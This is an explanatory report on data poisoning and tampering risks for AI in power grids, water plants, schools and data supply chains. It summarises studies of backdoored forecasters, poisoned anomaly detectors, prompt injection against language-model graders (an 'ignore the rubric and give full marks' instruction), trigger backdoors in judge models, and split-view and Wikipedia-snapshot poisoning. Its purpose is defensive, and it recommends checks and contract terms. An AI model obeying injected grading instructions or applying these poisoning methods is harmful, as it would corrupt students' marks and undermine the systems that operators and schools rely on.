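Utilities usually judge a forecasting model by its average error, but the damage an error causes depends on how they use the forecast. In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor that exploits this difference. It targets forecasts for solar panels and other small generators on a local distribution network, the part of the grid that delivers power to homes and businesses. A pattern hidden in recent readings makes the model return a false forecast the attacker has prepared.

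Earlier backdoors made forecasting models predict simple false patterns, usually at the start of the forecast period. Chen and colleagues worked out which hours mattered most to the network's schedule, then looked for real episodes in past data that would cause heavy losses if they appeared in those hours. In simulations of three scheduling tasks, their backdoor did more damage than an earlier method, even in a case where its forecasts deviated less. The attacker had to alter the training data and, later, the live input, but did not need to know the model's internal structure.

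Two obvious checks are therefore weak. Checking the average error on ordinary data won't reveal the tampering because, as with any backdoor, that error stays low. A test for implausible forecasts may also find nothing, because the false forecasts imitate real days. A second forecast from a model trained on separately stored data would be more useful, provided the operator compares the resulting schedules as well as the forecasts. Researchers have also started working on defences for such models, as in *The Target Betrays the Trigger* (2026).

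The difference between forecasting error and financial loss also appears in work on demand response, where a factory moves production to hours when electricity is cheap. Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, attacked a neural network that predicts German electricity prices. They altered the live inputs of a trained model, so this was an evasion attack, not data poisoning.

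One version of the attack pushed the predicted prices as far as possible from the original forecast. The other turned the daily price curve upside down, so that expensive hours looked cheap. The first version caused errors two to three times as large, but the second cost the factory more because the factory has to make the same amount each day. If the forecast is too high by the same amount in every hour, the cheapest hours are still the cheapest and the schedule does not change.

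When the input changes were small enough that a person would probably miss them, the factory kept about 90% of its savings from demand response. Changes five times as large, with the inverted curve, wiped out the savings of the most flexible factories, which had been 8.3% of their electricity costs. Kortmann and Cramer's 90% figure is no reassurance about poisoning, because an evasion attack affects one set of forecasts, while Agah and colleagues point out that a poisoned model stays wrong until someone retrains it.

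The stakes are higher after a blackout, when engineers reconnect customers in stages. Demand from each area is unusually high at first, and the small sections of grid that restart on their own have little spare power. Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, altered a few of the weather readings used to forecast that demand. In a simulated network with 123 buses, some stages of the recovery became impossible because generators either could not meet the real load or could not increase their output fast enough.

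This too was an evasion attack. But the weather data came from an outside service, and such services often lack strong protection against forgery. A utility may also save the same data for its next round of training, in which case an attacker who can falsify the weather readings can also poison the next model.

### Detectors that retrain on live plant data

Operators retrain anomaly detectors because the process the detectors monitor changes. Kravchik and colleagues cite a comparison of two recordings from the same test plant, which found that the process had changed enough between them to make a detector trained on the older recording useless.

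Retraining also makes the gradual tank attack possible. Moshe Kravchik and Asaf Shabtai co-wrote both of the 2020 studies that reached different conclusions about it. *Can't Boil This Frog*, from February, found the detector resistant, but their December paper with Battista Biggio found ways to poison it.

The February attacks used the false readings recorded at the plant, most of which were far outside the normal range. One tank level reading was 1.81 on a scale where the highest normal reading was 1. When the researchers made the false readings smaller, four of the ten attacks succeeded. Adding two related sensors to the model stopped three of them, and lowering the alarm threshold stopped the fourth.

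For the December paper, the researchers did not know the true water levels during the recorded attacks, so they rebuilt seven attacks from normal data. The false readings now differed from the true ones by no more than the width of the sensor's normal range. The poisoning still worked even though each detector modelled three or four signals, about as many as had protected the February detector, so the number of sensors cannot explain the reversal.

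The size and position of the false readings probably explain the difference. Both papers also tested the attack on artificial waves, and in both it was easier to hide a false value within the wave's usual range than one above its peak. In December the attacker could shift a value by 90% of the range from the lowest point, but by at most 50% from the highest, because a cap on the detector's output ruled out anything larger. The two detectors also differed in their scaling, their final layer and how long they trained, so other causes are possible.

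A dangerous reading may look ordinary. An attacker can make a tank overflow just by reporting that the water is low, which is also a normal reading whenever the pumps are about to start. A detector can catch the false reading by comparing it with the flow meters, but a poisoned detector may have learned to accept the mismatch.

Redundant sensors may not help much either. Kravchik and colleagues argue that they protect against faults but not against a deliberate attack, since they usually share a location, protection and a supplier.

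The December paper tested three defences that generally make the attacker use more poisoned samples, and they cost little in ordinary performance:

- On the SWaT data the researchers could lower the alarm threshold from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms.
- Longer input sequences reduced the detector's F1 score only slightly, from 0.846 with single readings to 0.828 with sequences of thirty.
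- Two detectors with different sequence lengths were harder to fool than either alone. For the larger of two attacks on artificial data, the attacker needed 8 samples against one detector, 5 against the other and 62 against the pair.

An attack that needs more poisoned samples also takes longer, because the detector in these experiments retrained after each one. At a plant that retrains weekly, an attack with three samples would take about three weeks, and the longest successful attack on the SWaT data, which needed 39, would take nine months. In that time a technician might replace the sensor, or the process might change enough to undo the attacker's work. The attacker would also need a copy of the detector to calculate each step, though a state might accept both this requirement and the long wait.

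Ozbek and colleagues (2026) shifted the focus from live retraining to stored data. Many plants build a detector from archived records and refresh it only occasionally, so an attacker or a careless employee can corrupt the detector without touching the running process. A badly merged export, a missing label or a wrong start time for an incident can put attack records into the "normal" archive.

The researchers compared such records with another kind of corruption by adding random noise to up to 10% of the normal records. The noise had little effect, but they tried only one strength of it, so the result does not show that detectors can withstand corrupted readings in general. The comparison does suggest that an operator should first check that the normal archive contains no known attacks, drills or equipment faults, using the dates in the plant's own incident log.

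All of these detector studies used data from one scaled-down plant with 51 recorded signals, and none tested the attack on running equipment. A full-size waterworks has more instruments whose readings an attacker would have to keep consistent, but probably also more places where an attacker could reach a sensor.

An attacker who poisons a detector must still interfere with the pumps or chemicals to cause physical damage, and the plant's other protections still work. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025), which concerns false live signals and not training data, surveys real incidents. It found that water systems were highly exposed, but that staff had so far stepped in by hand before contamination occurred. Staff can do this only if they notice that something is wrong, and a poisoned detector would raise no alarm during the attack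 it was meant to report. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that operators who rely too heavily on AI can miss safety information when the AI misses it.

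## What tampered data could do in tutoring, grading and student tracking

Schools and universities use AI to choose a student's next exercise, mark written work and identify students who may drop out. These systems learn from student records, so the students they assess also supply the training data. A student sends data to a tutoring program every day and may have reasons to make some of it misleading, whereas an outsider who wants to send false readings to a waterworks must first take over a sensor or an archive.

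Students have more influence over some training records than others. An essay grader trains on old essays and the marks teachers gave them. An early-warning system trains on past students' grades, attendance and online activity, along with the registrar's record of who dropped out. In both cases someone other than the student supplies the label. A tutoring program trains on its own log of right and wrong answers, so students supply the labels themselves and can falsify them by answering wrongly on purpose.

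### How a tutoring program estimates what a student knows

Knowledge tracing means estimating from a student's answers which skills the student has mastered. The classic method is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson described in 1994. It treats a narrow skill, such as adding two-digit numbers without carrying, as either learned or unlearned, and gives each skill four parameters:

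- P(L₀) is the chance that a student knows the skill before the first exercise.
- P(T) is the chance of learning it during any one exercise.
- P(G), the guess parameter, is the chance that a student who lacks the skill still answers correctly.
- P(S), the slip parameter, is the chance that a student who has the skill makes a mistake.

The University of Pennsylvania's *Knowledge Inference*, a lecture on the method, sets these at 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Its imaginary student gets the first exercise wrong, which lowers the estimate that the student knows the skill from 0.4 to 0.28. The second answer is correct. Either the student knew the skill and did not slip (0.28 × 0.7 = 0.196), or did not know it and guessed (0.72 × 0.2 = 0.144). Bayes' theorem gives the chance that the student knew it:

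0.196 / (0.196 + 0.144) ≈ 0.58

The student may also have learned the skill during the exercise, so the program adds a tenth of the remaining 0.42:

0.58 + 0.42 × 0.1 ≈ 0.62

Many programs let a student move on once the estimate passes a threshold. A common choice is 0.95, according to *How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery?* (Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues, 2025). In this example, two more correct answers would be enough, raising the estimate to 0.87 and then 0.96.

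A student's answers directly change only that student's estimate. But the model uses the same four parameters for everyone who practises a skill, and developers fit them to the logs of past students. Zhang and colleagues did this for Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp used in seven African countries. They tried every combination of values on a fine grid and kept the one that best matched the recorded answers. False answers in the logs can therefore affect students who did not submit them.

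Suppose a group of students copied correct answers from friends, and this raised the fitted guess parameter from 0.2 to 0.3. After the same two answers, an honest student's estimate would be 0.55 instead of 0.62, and the student would need three more correct answers instead of two to pass the threshold. The damage is modest, partly because Zhang and colleagues capped the guess and slip parameters at 0.3. Without a cap like this, bad logs could make the two parameters add up to more than 1, and a right answer would then lower the estimate. A fixed limit set by a programmer protected LOOP-LC's generator schedules in much the same way.

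### What careless answers do to the model

Students often try to get through educational software without learning, by guessing quickly or asking for hints until the program reveals the answer. Researchers call this gaming the system. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling*, treat it as a form of data poisoning. These students usually want to finish their homework, not corrupt the model, but their false records affect training in the same way as deliberate tampering.

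The researchers used two American datasets. The larger holds 942,752 records from 1,709 middle-school students who used the ASSISTments maths system between 2004 and 2006. The smaller holds 240,237 actions by 59 high-school students who used an algebra tutor for a school year. The researchers trained three models on each dataset: a Bayesian model, a regression called the additive factors model that counts how often a student has practised a skill, and a neural network that processes the answers in order. They simulated three kinds of gaming in 5%, 25% or 50% of the training data and left the test data unchanged.

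They measured accuracy by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the model gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

| Simulated behaviour | Change to the training data | Average change in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | Correct answers become wrong, with a response time of one second | −15.2% |
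| Hint abuse | Bursts of hint requests, about half of them followed by a quick correct answer | −1.83% (larger dataset only) |
| Patterned guessing | Several quick wrong answers, then the right one | About 0% |

The changes are relative, so a model with an AUC of 0.80 would fall to about 0.68 after the average loss from random errors. The worst loss was 28.08%, for the additive factors model on the smaller dataset with half the data poisoned. A loss of that size would take an AUC of 0.80 down to about 0.58, not much better than chance.

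This worst case came from a test in which most of the students also appeared in the training data, practising other skills. Liu and colleagues ran a second test on students who were not in the training data, as when a school trains a model on one year's students and uses it with the next. The losses were smaller. On the larger dataset, with half the data poisoned, the additive factors model lost 7.54% and the neural network 18.2%.

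The name "random errors" is slightly misleading, because the simulation only turned right answers into wrong ones. A student who guesses blindly among four options is right about a quarter of the time, so the simulated data looks more like students failing on purpose. The one-second response times cannot have caused the damage, because the models used only the student, the skill and whether the answer was correct.

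Patterned guessing did little harm, probably because the models could absorb it. A Bayesian model can attribute the extra errors to guesses and slips, and a neural network can learn the pattern as ordinary behaviour. Liu and colleagues point out that this also means the models fail to detect bad data. If a model fits clicking through the options as well as it fits real practice, it may estimate the same progress for both.

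No plausible group of students could corrupt half the training data in a national system. The lowest rate, 5%, is more realistic, and it did a surprising amount of damage, generally causing a third to half of the loss caused by poisoning 50%. In the smaller dataset, 5% of the training records is about what two or three students produced in the year. A school that trained a model on its own logs could easily have that many careless students, even without an attacker. The original logs already contained some real gaming, so the experiment measured the effect of adding more.

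The larger gap is that AUC does not measure the effect on teaching. It depends only on the order of the predictions. If bad data lowered every estimate by the same proportion, AUC would stay the same, but fewer students would reach the 0.95 threshold and many would repeat exercises they had already mastered. Conversely, a fall in AUC might hardly change which exercise comes next. Liu and colleagues expect students who abuse hints to get work that is too hard and careless students to get work that is too easy, but they did not test this. Both datasets came from mathematics, so the results may not apply to subjects where answers are harder to mark.

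### Early-warning systems and schools that train together

The same weakness of AUC matters when a college predicts who will drop out. Suppose it has records of 1,000 past students, 200 of whom dropped out, and an intruder picks 50 of those 200 at random and marks them as graduates. A model that fits the altered records well will predict about three-quarters of the true risk for everyone:

predicted risk ≈ 150/200 × true risk = 0.75 × true risk

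If tampering makes a student whose real risk is 40% appear at 30%, a college that offers help to anyone above 35% will miss this student, even though the order of the students, and so the AUC, has barely changed. If the college instead contacts the 100 students with the highest predicted risk, the tampering makes almost no difference. An intruder who altered the records of a single degree programme would do harm under either policy, because that programme's students would rank lower on the list.

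One college may have too few dropouts to train a good model, and privacy rules may stop it from sharing records with others. Federated learning is a way round this. Each school trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the resulting parameters to a coordinator, who averages them and returns the average for another round. With nₖ records at school k and n in total, the average is:

w = Σ (nₖ / n) × wₖ

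Khalil, Shakya and Liu (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Data-Driven Education*, compared federated learning with ordinary training on educational data and tested both against label-flipping attacks. Federated learning predicted about as well, and it held up better under attack.

Averaging explains only part of that advantage. If 30% of the labels at one of ten equal-sized schools are flipped, 3% of all the labels are false, but pooling the ten schools' records would dilute the false labels just as much. Federated learning also leaves each school's records at the school, so an intruder who breaks into one school can alter only that school's data, rather than every school's data in a pooled archive.

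False records are harder to find, though. The coordinator receives model parameters, not transcripts, so it cannot notice that a student recorded as a graduate stopped attending in October. It can look for a school whose parameters differ from the rest, but a college with many part-time students may differ for good reasons. With ten equally weighted schools, a dishonest one can also cancel the effect of averaging by multiplying its change to the model by ten, unless the coordinator limits the size of each school's change. Federated learning therefore probably makes large-scale tampering harder to carry out but small-scale tampering harder to detect. Each school can still inspect its own records, which works if the school is honest and its staff have time.

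### Attacks on graders through the submitted work

Older automated graders needed a large archive of marked answers, which an attacker could poison. Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Important You should give me full credits!* that a language model can grade from a written rubric with no local training. A school that grades this way has no archive of its own for a student to corrupt. But a student can still attack the grader through prompt injection, by writing instructions to the model in the answer.

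The researchers collected 100 real student answers to each of 30 questions in artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science. They added the same attack text to answers to many different questions, since students rarely know exam questions beforehand. They counted an attack as successful if the score rose at all. Across five language models, the average success rate was 56.9%.

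They tried three kinds of attack. The simplest was an instruction, written by a person, to ignore the rubric and give full marks. On Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, it raised every answer's score, by an average of 40% to 83% of the full score range, depending on the dataset. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted it more than 90% of the time. The second kind, written and refined by another language model, generally worked less well. The third, which added 32 invented examples of answers given full marks, was the most effective overall, even against Claude.

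Warning the grader about such tricks helped, but the handwritten and invented-example attacks still succeeded more than 30% of the time on most models. A separate program that screened answers before grading did better, but the invented examples would still raise between 15% and 23% of scores, even if the school could recover the correct score for every answer the program caught. These five models are smaller or older than the best now available, so the percentages may soon be out of date.

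Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *GradingAttack*, tested seven open models by adding an instruction to pretend the answer was correct. The average success rate was between 38% and 49% on each of five datasets, and the attack succeeded nearly every time on one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Those averages probably overstate what a student could do. When the instruction was tested in different positions, it worked 49% of the time at the end of the whole grading prompt, which a student may not control, but between 15% and 30% of the time next to the student's answer.

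The effect on marks can be large in a real exam. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) describes adding a one-sentence demand for the top score to the end of school-leaving essays. With a simple, unprotected prompt, the essays gained an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale, with gains ranging from 2 to 16 points.

These attacks all act on the input, so cleaning the training data would not stop them. But they can poison a later grader if the college trains it on that year's essays and marks. Unless a teacher has corrected the inflated marks, the training data will pair the students' odd sentence with high scores, as the fifty essays described earlier did to create a backdoor.

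Nobody has tested such a backdoor in a school grader, but researchers have tested one in a close equivalent, the language models that developers use as judges to score other models' output. Developers sometimes train these judges on human ratings. *BadJudge* (2025) found that poisoning 1% of a judge's training data with a single-word trigger tripled the attacker's score. If a university trained a grader on 5,000 marked essays, 1% would be 50 essays. A student using the trigger could also attract less suspicion than the attacker in the experiment, because a university expects some essays to get top marks, whereas a judge's developer may closely examine a model that scores suspiciously well.

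### A poisoned tutor from a supplier

A tutoring chatbot usually runs on a foundation model, a large general model that another organisation trained. Researchers have tested some of the steps needed to poison a tutor through such a model, but not on a tutor in use.

Tampered data can plant medical misinformation, as in the *Nature Medicine* study, and it can also overwrite facts that a model already has. In *Layer of Truth* (2025), models received further training on text that contradicted their earlier correct answers, and one model changed its answer from "puck" to "ball". When all the new text was poisoned, the change began after about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. The models tended to switch abruptly from the true answer to the false one, and some facts were easier to overturn than others. A school's check of a tutor in September would therefore be weak evidence about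 an updated version in January.

Tampered data can also slant a model's answers about a subject, at least in small models. *Propaganda AI* (2025) reports fine-tuning four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 100 hostile question-and-answer pairs about one public figure, mixed with 100 balanced pairs on other topics. The models then gave strongly negative answers about that person without any special trigger in the question. The slant can also be hidden in data that looks harmless. The examples in *Phantom Transfer* appeared to teach a model to answer briefly, but they also made it favour a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom. A supplier that wanted a history tutor to give short answers might well accept such a dataset.

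An attacker could try to plant the bias earlier, in pretraining. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) found that bias planted this way could survive later training and tilt the model's comparisons of facts and products for every user. But Graf and colleagues found that larger models lost more of a planted preference in fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much bias would remain in a model used in classrooms.

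These experiments asked the model questions directly. A commercial tutor also has the supplier's instructions, perhaps a textbook to consult, and filters on what it may display. These might block a planted error, or might not. Attackers can also target the filters. *BadJudge* poisoned 10% of the training data for a filter against toxic language, which then passed 89% of the toxic prompts. It is conjecture that an attacker could combine these attacks to make a tutor teach one false version of an election, or give electrical apprentices one unsafe procedure, and answer everything else correctly.

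Students may not notice when a chatbot tutor is wrong. For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues built a statistics chatbot and planted specific factual errors in it by hand. The 177 participants had a textbook and a search engine, and earned a small bonus for reporting problems. They had about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Participants who encountered the errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% in a group whose chatbot made none. The errors did the most harm to people who knew little about the subject, the group tutors are meant to help.

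*When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) reports a contrary result from a randomised study of 252 learners. Those whose feedback on maths problems always contained an error still learned more than those who got no feedback. The researchers think these learners noticed the mistakes and spent longer working out what was wrong. The group whose feedback was wrong half the time showed no statistically significant gain. This may mean that occasional errors do more harm than constant ones, although one experiment can't settle that. If so, it would help an attacker, who has good reason to keep planted errors rare.

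Trials of AI tutors may not measure this risk. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a British classroom trial in which human experts supervised the AI tutor's sessions. A school that used the same tutor without those experts would depend on its students to catch a planted error, and the statistics learners reported about one in seven errors.

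## Accepting datasets and models from outside suppliers

Utilities and schools buy most of their AI products, so several other organisations have usually handled the training data before the product reaches them. Each of those organisations can check only some facts about what it received.

### From a web page to a classroom

Suppose someone adds an unsafe wiring instruction to a web page. A crawler copies the page into a public archive such as Common Crawl. A dataset curator selects pages from the archive, strips out menus and advertisements, and publishes the remaining text. A developer trains a foundation model on that text, a software company builds a tutor on the model, and a college buys the tutor for its electrical apprentices.

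A curator can confirm that a page is exactly as the crawler stored it, because Common Crawl records a digital fingerprint of every page. But the curator usually can't tell who wrote each sentence. Graf and colleagues note that current filters evaluate each page as a single document, without separating the owner's text from visitors' comments. WordPress runs 85.2% of the pages with comments in their sample. When the researchers set up a private WordPress site with its default settings, it accepted anonymous comments posted by a program.

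The developer can confirm that the dataset matches what the curator published, and can search it for known problems. The software company gets either a file of the model's parameters or paid access to a model on the developer's computers. It can't reconstruct the training data from either, so it relies on what the developer discloses. The college can examine little more than the tutor's answers and the contract.

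Text from real poisoning projects has already reached public datasets. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 564 distinct documents from three sites in Common Crawl's archives from the first half of 2026. Fourteen came from Poison Fountain, the protest project described earlier, and the rest came from two sites that trap crawlers in endless pages of generated text. One page from such a trap, captured in early 2025, had reached FineWeb, a public dataset for pretraining.

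The tools' developers ran all three sites. The researchers also checked an independent site that served Poison Fountain's text, and Common Crawl had no record of it. There is now proof that protesters' text enters the archive, but still no proof that it has changed a model. Filters may not stop such text, since one public pipeline for computer code kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code.

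### Expired domains and split-view poisoning

Some image datasets are published as lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. Curators do this because of copyright, privacy and the cost of storage. The developer may therefore receive different pictures from the ones the curator saw, and an attack that exploits this difference is called split-view poisoning.

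When a dataset is a list of web addresses, an attacker can change its images by buying domain names that their owners have let lapse and serving new images at the old addresses. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated the price of this attack for ten datasets. In each, $60 a year or less was enough to control at least 0.01% of the images. For LAION-400M, which lists 408 million images, that is about 40,000. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled 0.1% of another list, COYO-700M, on the day of its release. Its compilers had taken nearly a year to collect the addresses, and some of the domains had already expired.

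The researchers tested the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and left the captions alone because someone who buys a domain can't change them. The attack made the trained model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. In another test, it made a safety filter classify a chosen picture as obscene more than 90% of the time.

The researchers also bought some of the expired domains and recorded who requested the missing pictures. They counted more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned. They sent no pictures in response and found no sign that anyone had used the attack before.

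Split-view poisoning mainly threatens models that learn from images, such as one that detects cracked insulators in drone photographs. Text datasets such as FineWeb contain the text itself rather than links to it, so every developer gets the same copy. Someone who buys an expired domain can still put false text into the next crawl, but the curator's filters will then process it.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

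Wikipedia's volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but developers train models on periodic copies of the encyclopedia, called snapshots. A false edit that is present when a snapshot is taken stays in that snapshot permanently. Timing an edit to exploit this is called frontrunning.

The timing was predictable when Carlini and colleagues studied it. Wikipedia copied its English articles twice a month, in the order of their ID numbers and at nearly the same speed each time, and it published the starting time. An attacker could estimate when the process would reach a particular article:

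expected time = start of this snapshot + (time the article was copied last time − start of last snapshot)

If the last snapshot of Wikipedia began at midnight and reached an article at 9:00, the next one that begins at midnight should also reach it at about 9:00. Most predictions were within half an hour of the researchers' best estimate of the true time, though that estimate was uncertain too. An attacker has to edit the article before the snapshot reaches it, but late enough that volunteers don't have time to undo the edit. The researchers estimated that an attacker who best balanced these two risks could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles.

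To reach that figure, the attacker would have to edit every article, and Wikipedia would block the accounts long before then. It is more useful as the average chance that one well-timed edit gets into the snapshot. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned articles, the number of documents that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments, would need about 3,800 edits:

250 / 0.065 ≈ 3,800

That is about a fiftieth of the attempts needed when posting comments on random web pages, although Wikipedia's volunteers are probably more watchful than most website owners.

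Smaller editions are often easier targets. Carlini and colleagues examined 35 languages besides English, and 22 had a higher estimate than English, with the highest at 25.3%. This matters most to schools that teach in a language with little other text online.

### What curators have fixed since 2023

The remedy for split-view poisoning is a cryptographic hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. The same file always gives the same number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that matches it. The curator publishes the hash h of each original picture, and the developer accepts a downloaded picture x only if

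SHA-256(x) = h

Six of the datasets in the study now include these hashes, and the researchers added an optional hash check to the most popular download tool. But three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had none. Two older face datasets had hashes, either from the start or added later, but most of the download programs people wrote for them ignored the hashes.

Checking pictures against their original hashes also throws away a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million pictures in the 2018 dataset CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Website owners had probably resized or recompressed most of the others. A developer who enforced the check would keep only a third of the dataset, which is a strong reason not to enforce it. Hashes that tolerate small changes would keep more, but an attacker can design a poisoned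 picture to match them.

For frontrunning, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying the articles in random order over a whole day. Volunteers took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so this would protect about 90% of articles from an edit made at a random time:

1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 0.90

Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply the corrections made in the meantime. That would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

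Wikipedia has changed its snapshots since then, though not in these ways. Wikimedia, the organisation that runs it, stopped the mid-month copies in January 2026, according to Wikimedia Phabricator, its engineers' task tracker. It now publishes snapshots monthly and directs users to a new format. Fewer snapshots give an attacker fewer chances, but developers may use each one for longer. The new files come from a stored table of article histories, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*. If the new process copies every article as it stood at a single moment, frontrunning could become easier, because an attacker would no longer have to estimate a separate time for each article.

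### What each check proves

The May 2025 joint guidance from the NSA, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and four other agencies recommends hashes and several other checks on outside data. The table shows what a buyer learns from the main checks.

| Check | What it proves | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file has not changed since someone computed the hash | Poisoned samples that were already in the file |
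| Digital signature | The holder of a particular key approved this version | A dishonest or mistaken signer, or a stolen key |
| Provenance log | Which account added or changed each record, and when | False data from an authorised contributor |
| Agreement between sources | Several sources contain the same statement | Copies of one false source, or an attacker who posts widely |
| Supplier certification | The supplier has taken responsibility for a written statement | Poisoned samples that nobody has found |

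The agencies want organisations to check a dataset for malicious or inaccurate material before they store and sign it, because a hash can only reveal changes made after it was created. If an intruder alters a utility's archive in March and the utility hashes it in June, checking the hash before each later training run will not detect the alteration.

A digital signature connects a hash to a person or organisation. The agencies recommend that the supplier sign the original data, that anyone who changes it sign the new version, and that both use signature methods that can resist quantum computers. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without naming the algorithms. The findings do not affect the US post-quantum standards, so suppliers that signed datasets with older methods should sign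 them again under those standards.

A provenance log is most useful after somebody has found a problem. If a contractor turns out to be dishonest, the log can be used to find every record they supplied and every model trained on those records. The agencies want a log that people can add to but not rewrite, with each changed record stored as a new entry. They also want the organisation to verify the database before each training run, and to stop and audit the database if the check fails. These measures would not expose the clean-label attack on the essay grader, because every entry in the log would be correct.

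The agencies advise checking for agreement between sources when data is crawled from the web, where no trusted original exists to hash. Their example is to accept a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This method works less well for text, because a developer who kept only repeated statements would lose most original writing, and an attacker with an automated posting tool could repeat a false claim on thousands of pages.

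Comparing data from different sources works better inside an organisation, where the sources can be independent. A utility can compare its recorded electricity demand with customers' meter readings, and a college can compare its dropout records with attendance records. Agreement is good evidence that the data has not been tampered with when no single intruder could have changed both sources.

The agencies admit that these measures leave a gap for foundation models. They call filtering web-scale data "a best-effort endeavor" and consider it impractical, for now, to prescribe exact methods. They also advise organisations not to use web-crawled data they can't examine thoroughly. Taken literally, this advice would stop nearly every school and utility from training on such data, but the language models they buy have already been trained on it. For those models, the agencies rely on assurances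 from the supplier.

### What a certificate is worth

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners urge buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free from "known compromised data". Because the certificate covers only known problems, a supplier can truthfully sign it without having checked thoroughly.

Searching for known bad material can work well if somebody has compiled a list of it. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported links to child abuse images in LAION-5B, which lists more than five billion pictures. LAION (2024), its publisher, cleaned the dataset using lists of links and hashes from child protection groups. Stanford had found 1,673 references, and LAION removed 2,236 links after searching with the groups' lists, according to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*.

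There seems to be no comparable list of poisoned training text, and Poison Fountain shows why one would be hard to maintain. It generates new text for each request, so Common Crawl's 14 captures contained 14 different documents. A hash of one would not have matched any of the others. Zhang and colleagues could identify the documents only because they knew which web address had served them.

A certificate that data contains no known poisoned samples can also penalise the more honest supplier, because a developer who has never checked can sign it without lying. The developers of Apertus, an open language model from Switzerland, could not truthfully sign one, because they deliberately put a very small number of poisoned examples in its pretraining data for research. *Apertus* (2025) discloses the trigger, a short string of characters after an English question, and the intended effect, an answer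 in German. The developers chose a harmless behaviour that later training could easily overwrite.

Many vendors know even less about a model's training data than the model's developer does. A tutoring company can vouch for the examples it used in fine-tuning, but it can only repeat what the developer told it about the pretraining data. The developer, in turn, may not know who wrote a particular web page in that data.

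A better certificate would list the main data sources and collection dates, describe the supplier's searches and filters, and report what they found. The agencies come close to this when they suggest that suppliers provide test results for their filters. Graf and colleagues point out that attackers can use full disclosure to learn how to get past the filters. A supplier could reduce that risk by showing the details only to an independent auditor or to buyers under a confidentiality agreement.

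Even a weak certificate has some value. It gives the buyer a legal claim if the supplier concealed a known problem, and someone at the supplier has to decide whether to sign it.

### Questions and contract terms

Specific questions will usually tell a buyer more than a general assurance. These suit both utilities and schools:

- Which foundation model does the product use, in which version, and on whose computers does it run?
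- What data did the vendor add, who wrote or labelled it, and who checked it?
- How many records came from the largest single contributor?
- Does the vendor train on customers' data, and can one customer's data change the model that another uses?
- How will the vendor announce a new version, and can the buyer keep the old one for a while?
- Which parts of the product still work with the AI switched off?

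A vendor that can't name its foundation model may have bought access through another company. If so, the buyer needs the same answers from that company.

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend writing many of these points into contracts for industrial equipment. They want vendors to state which AI features a product contains, because some devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection. They also recommend a software bill of materials (a list of the components in a program) and an account of where the product's models came from and where they run.

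An ordinary software bill of materials covers program code and may not mention training data. The buyer should ask the vendor to add the name and version of each model, the hash of its parameter file and the datasets used for fine-tuning. The list can't show that any of these are free of tampering. But if researchers discover a backdoor in a widely used model, a utility with thirty AI products can search its lists that afternoon to find which products use the model, instead of writing to every vendor.

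Contracts usually require vendors to report software vulnerabilities. A poisoned model may have no faulty code, so an ordinary clause might not cover it. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest a broader requirement that vendors tell customers about any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. This would cover a planted error even before anyone knew that an attacker, rather than an accident or drift, had caused it.

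The agencies also want the operator, not the vendor, to control when AI features are on. That control is of little use if the product can't function without them. A pump controller might return to fixed settings, but a tutoring program that generates every exercise with a language model would have no exercises to give the student. Before signing, the buyer should ask for a demonstration with the AI switched off.

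Where the model runs also affects what a buyer can verify. If it runs on the buyer's own computers, the buyer can hash the parameter file to confirm that it hasn't changed since the last test. If it runs on the supplier's computers, the buyer has no file to hash and must trust any promise not to change the model without notice. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to ask whether a product can run on site or without a constant connection to the vendor. However, few schools could run a large language model themselves, and an isolated model may miss useful corrections as well as harmful changes.

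### What the law requires in December 2026

The joint guidance and the advice on industrial AI are voluntary, but a utility or school can make the recommendations enforceable by including them in its contract with a supplier.

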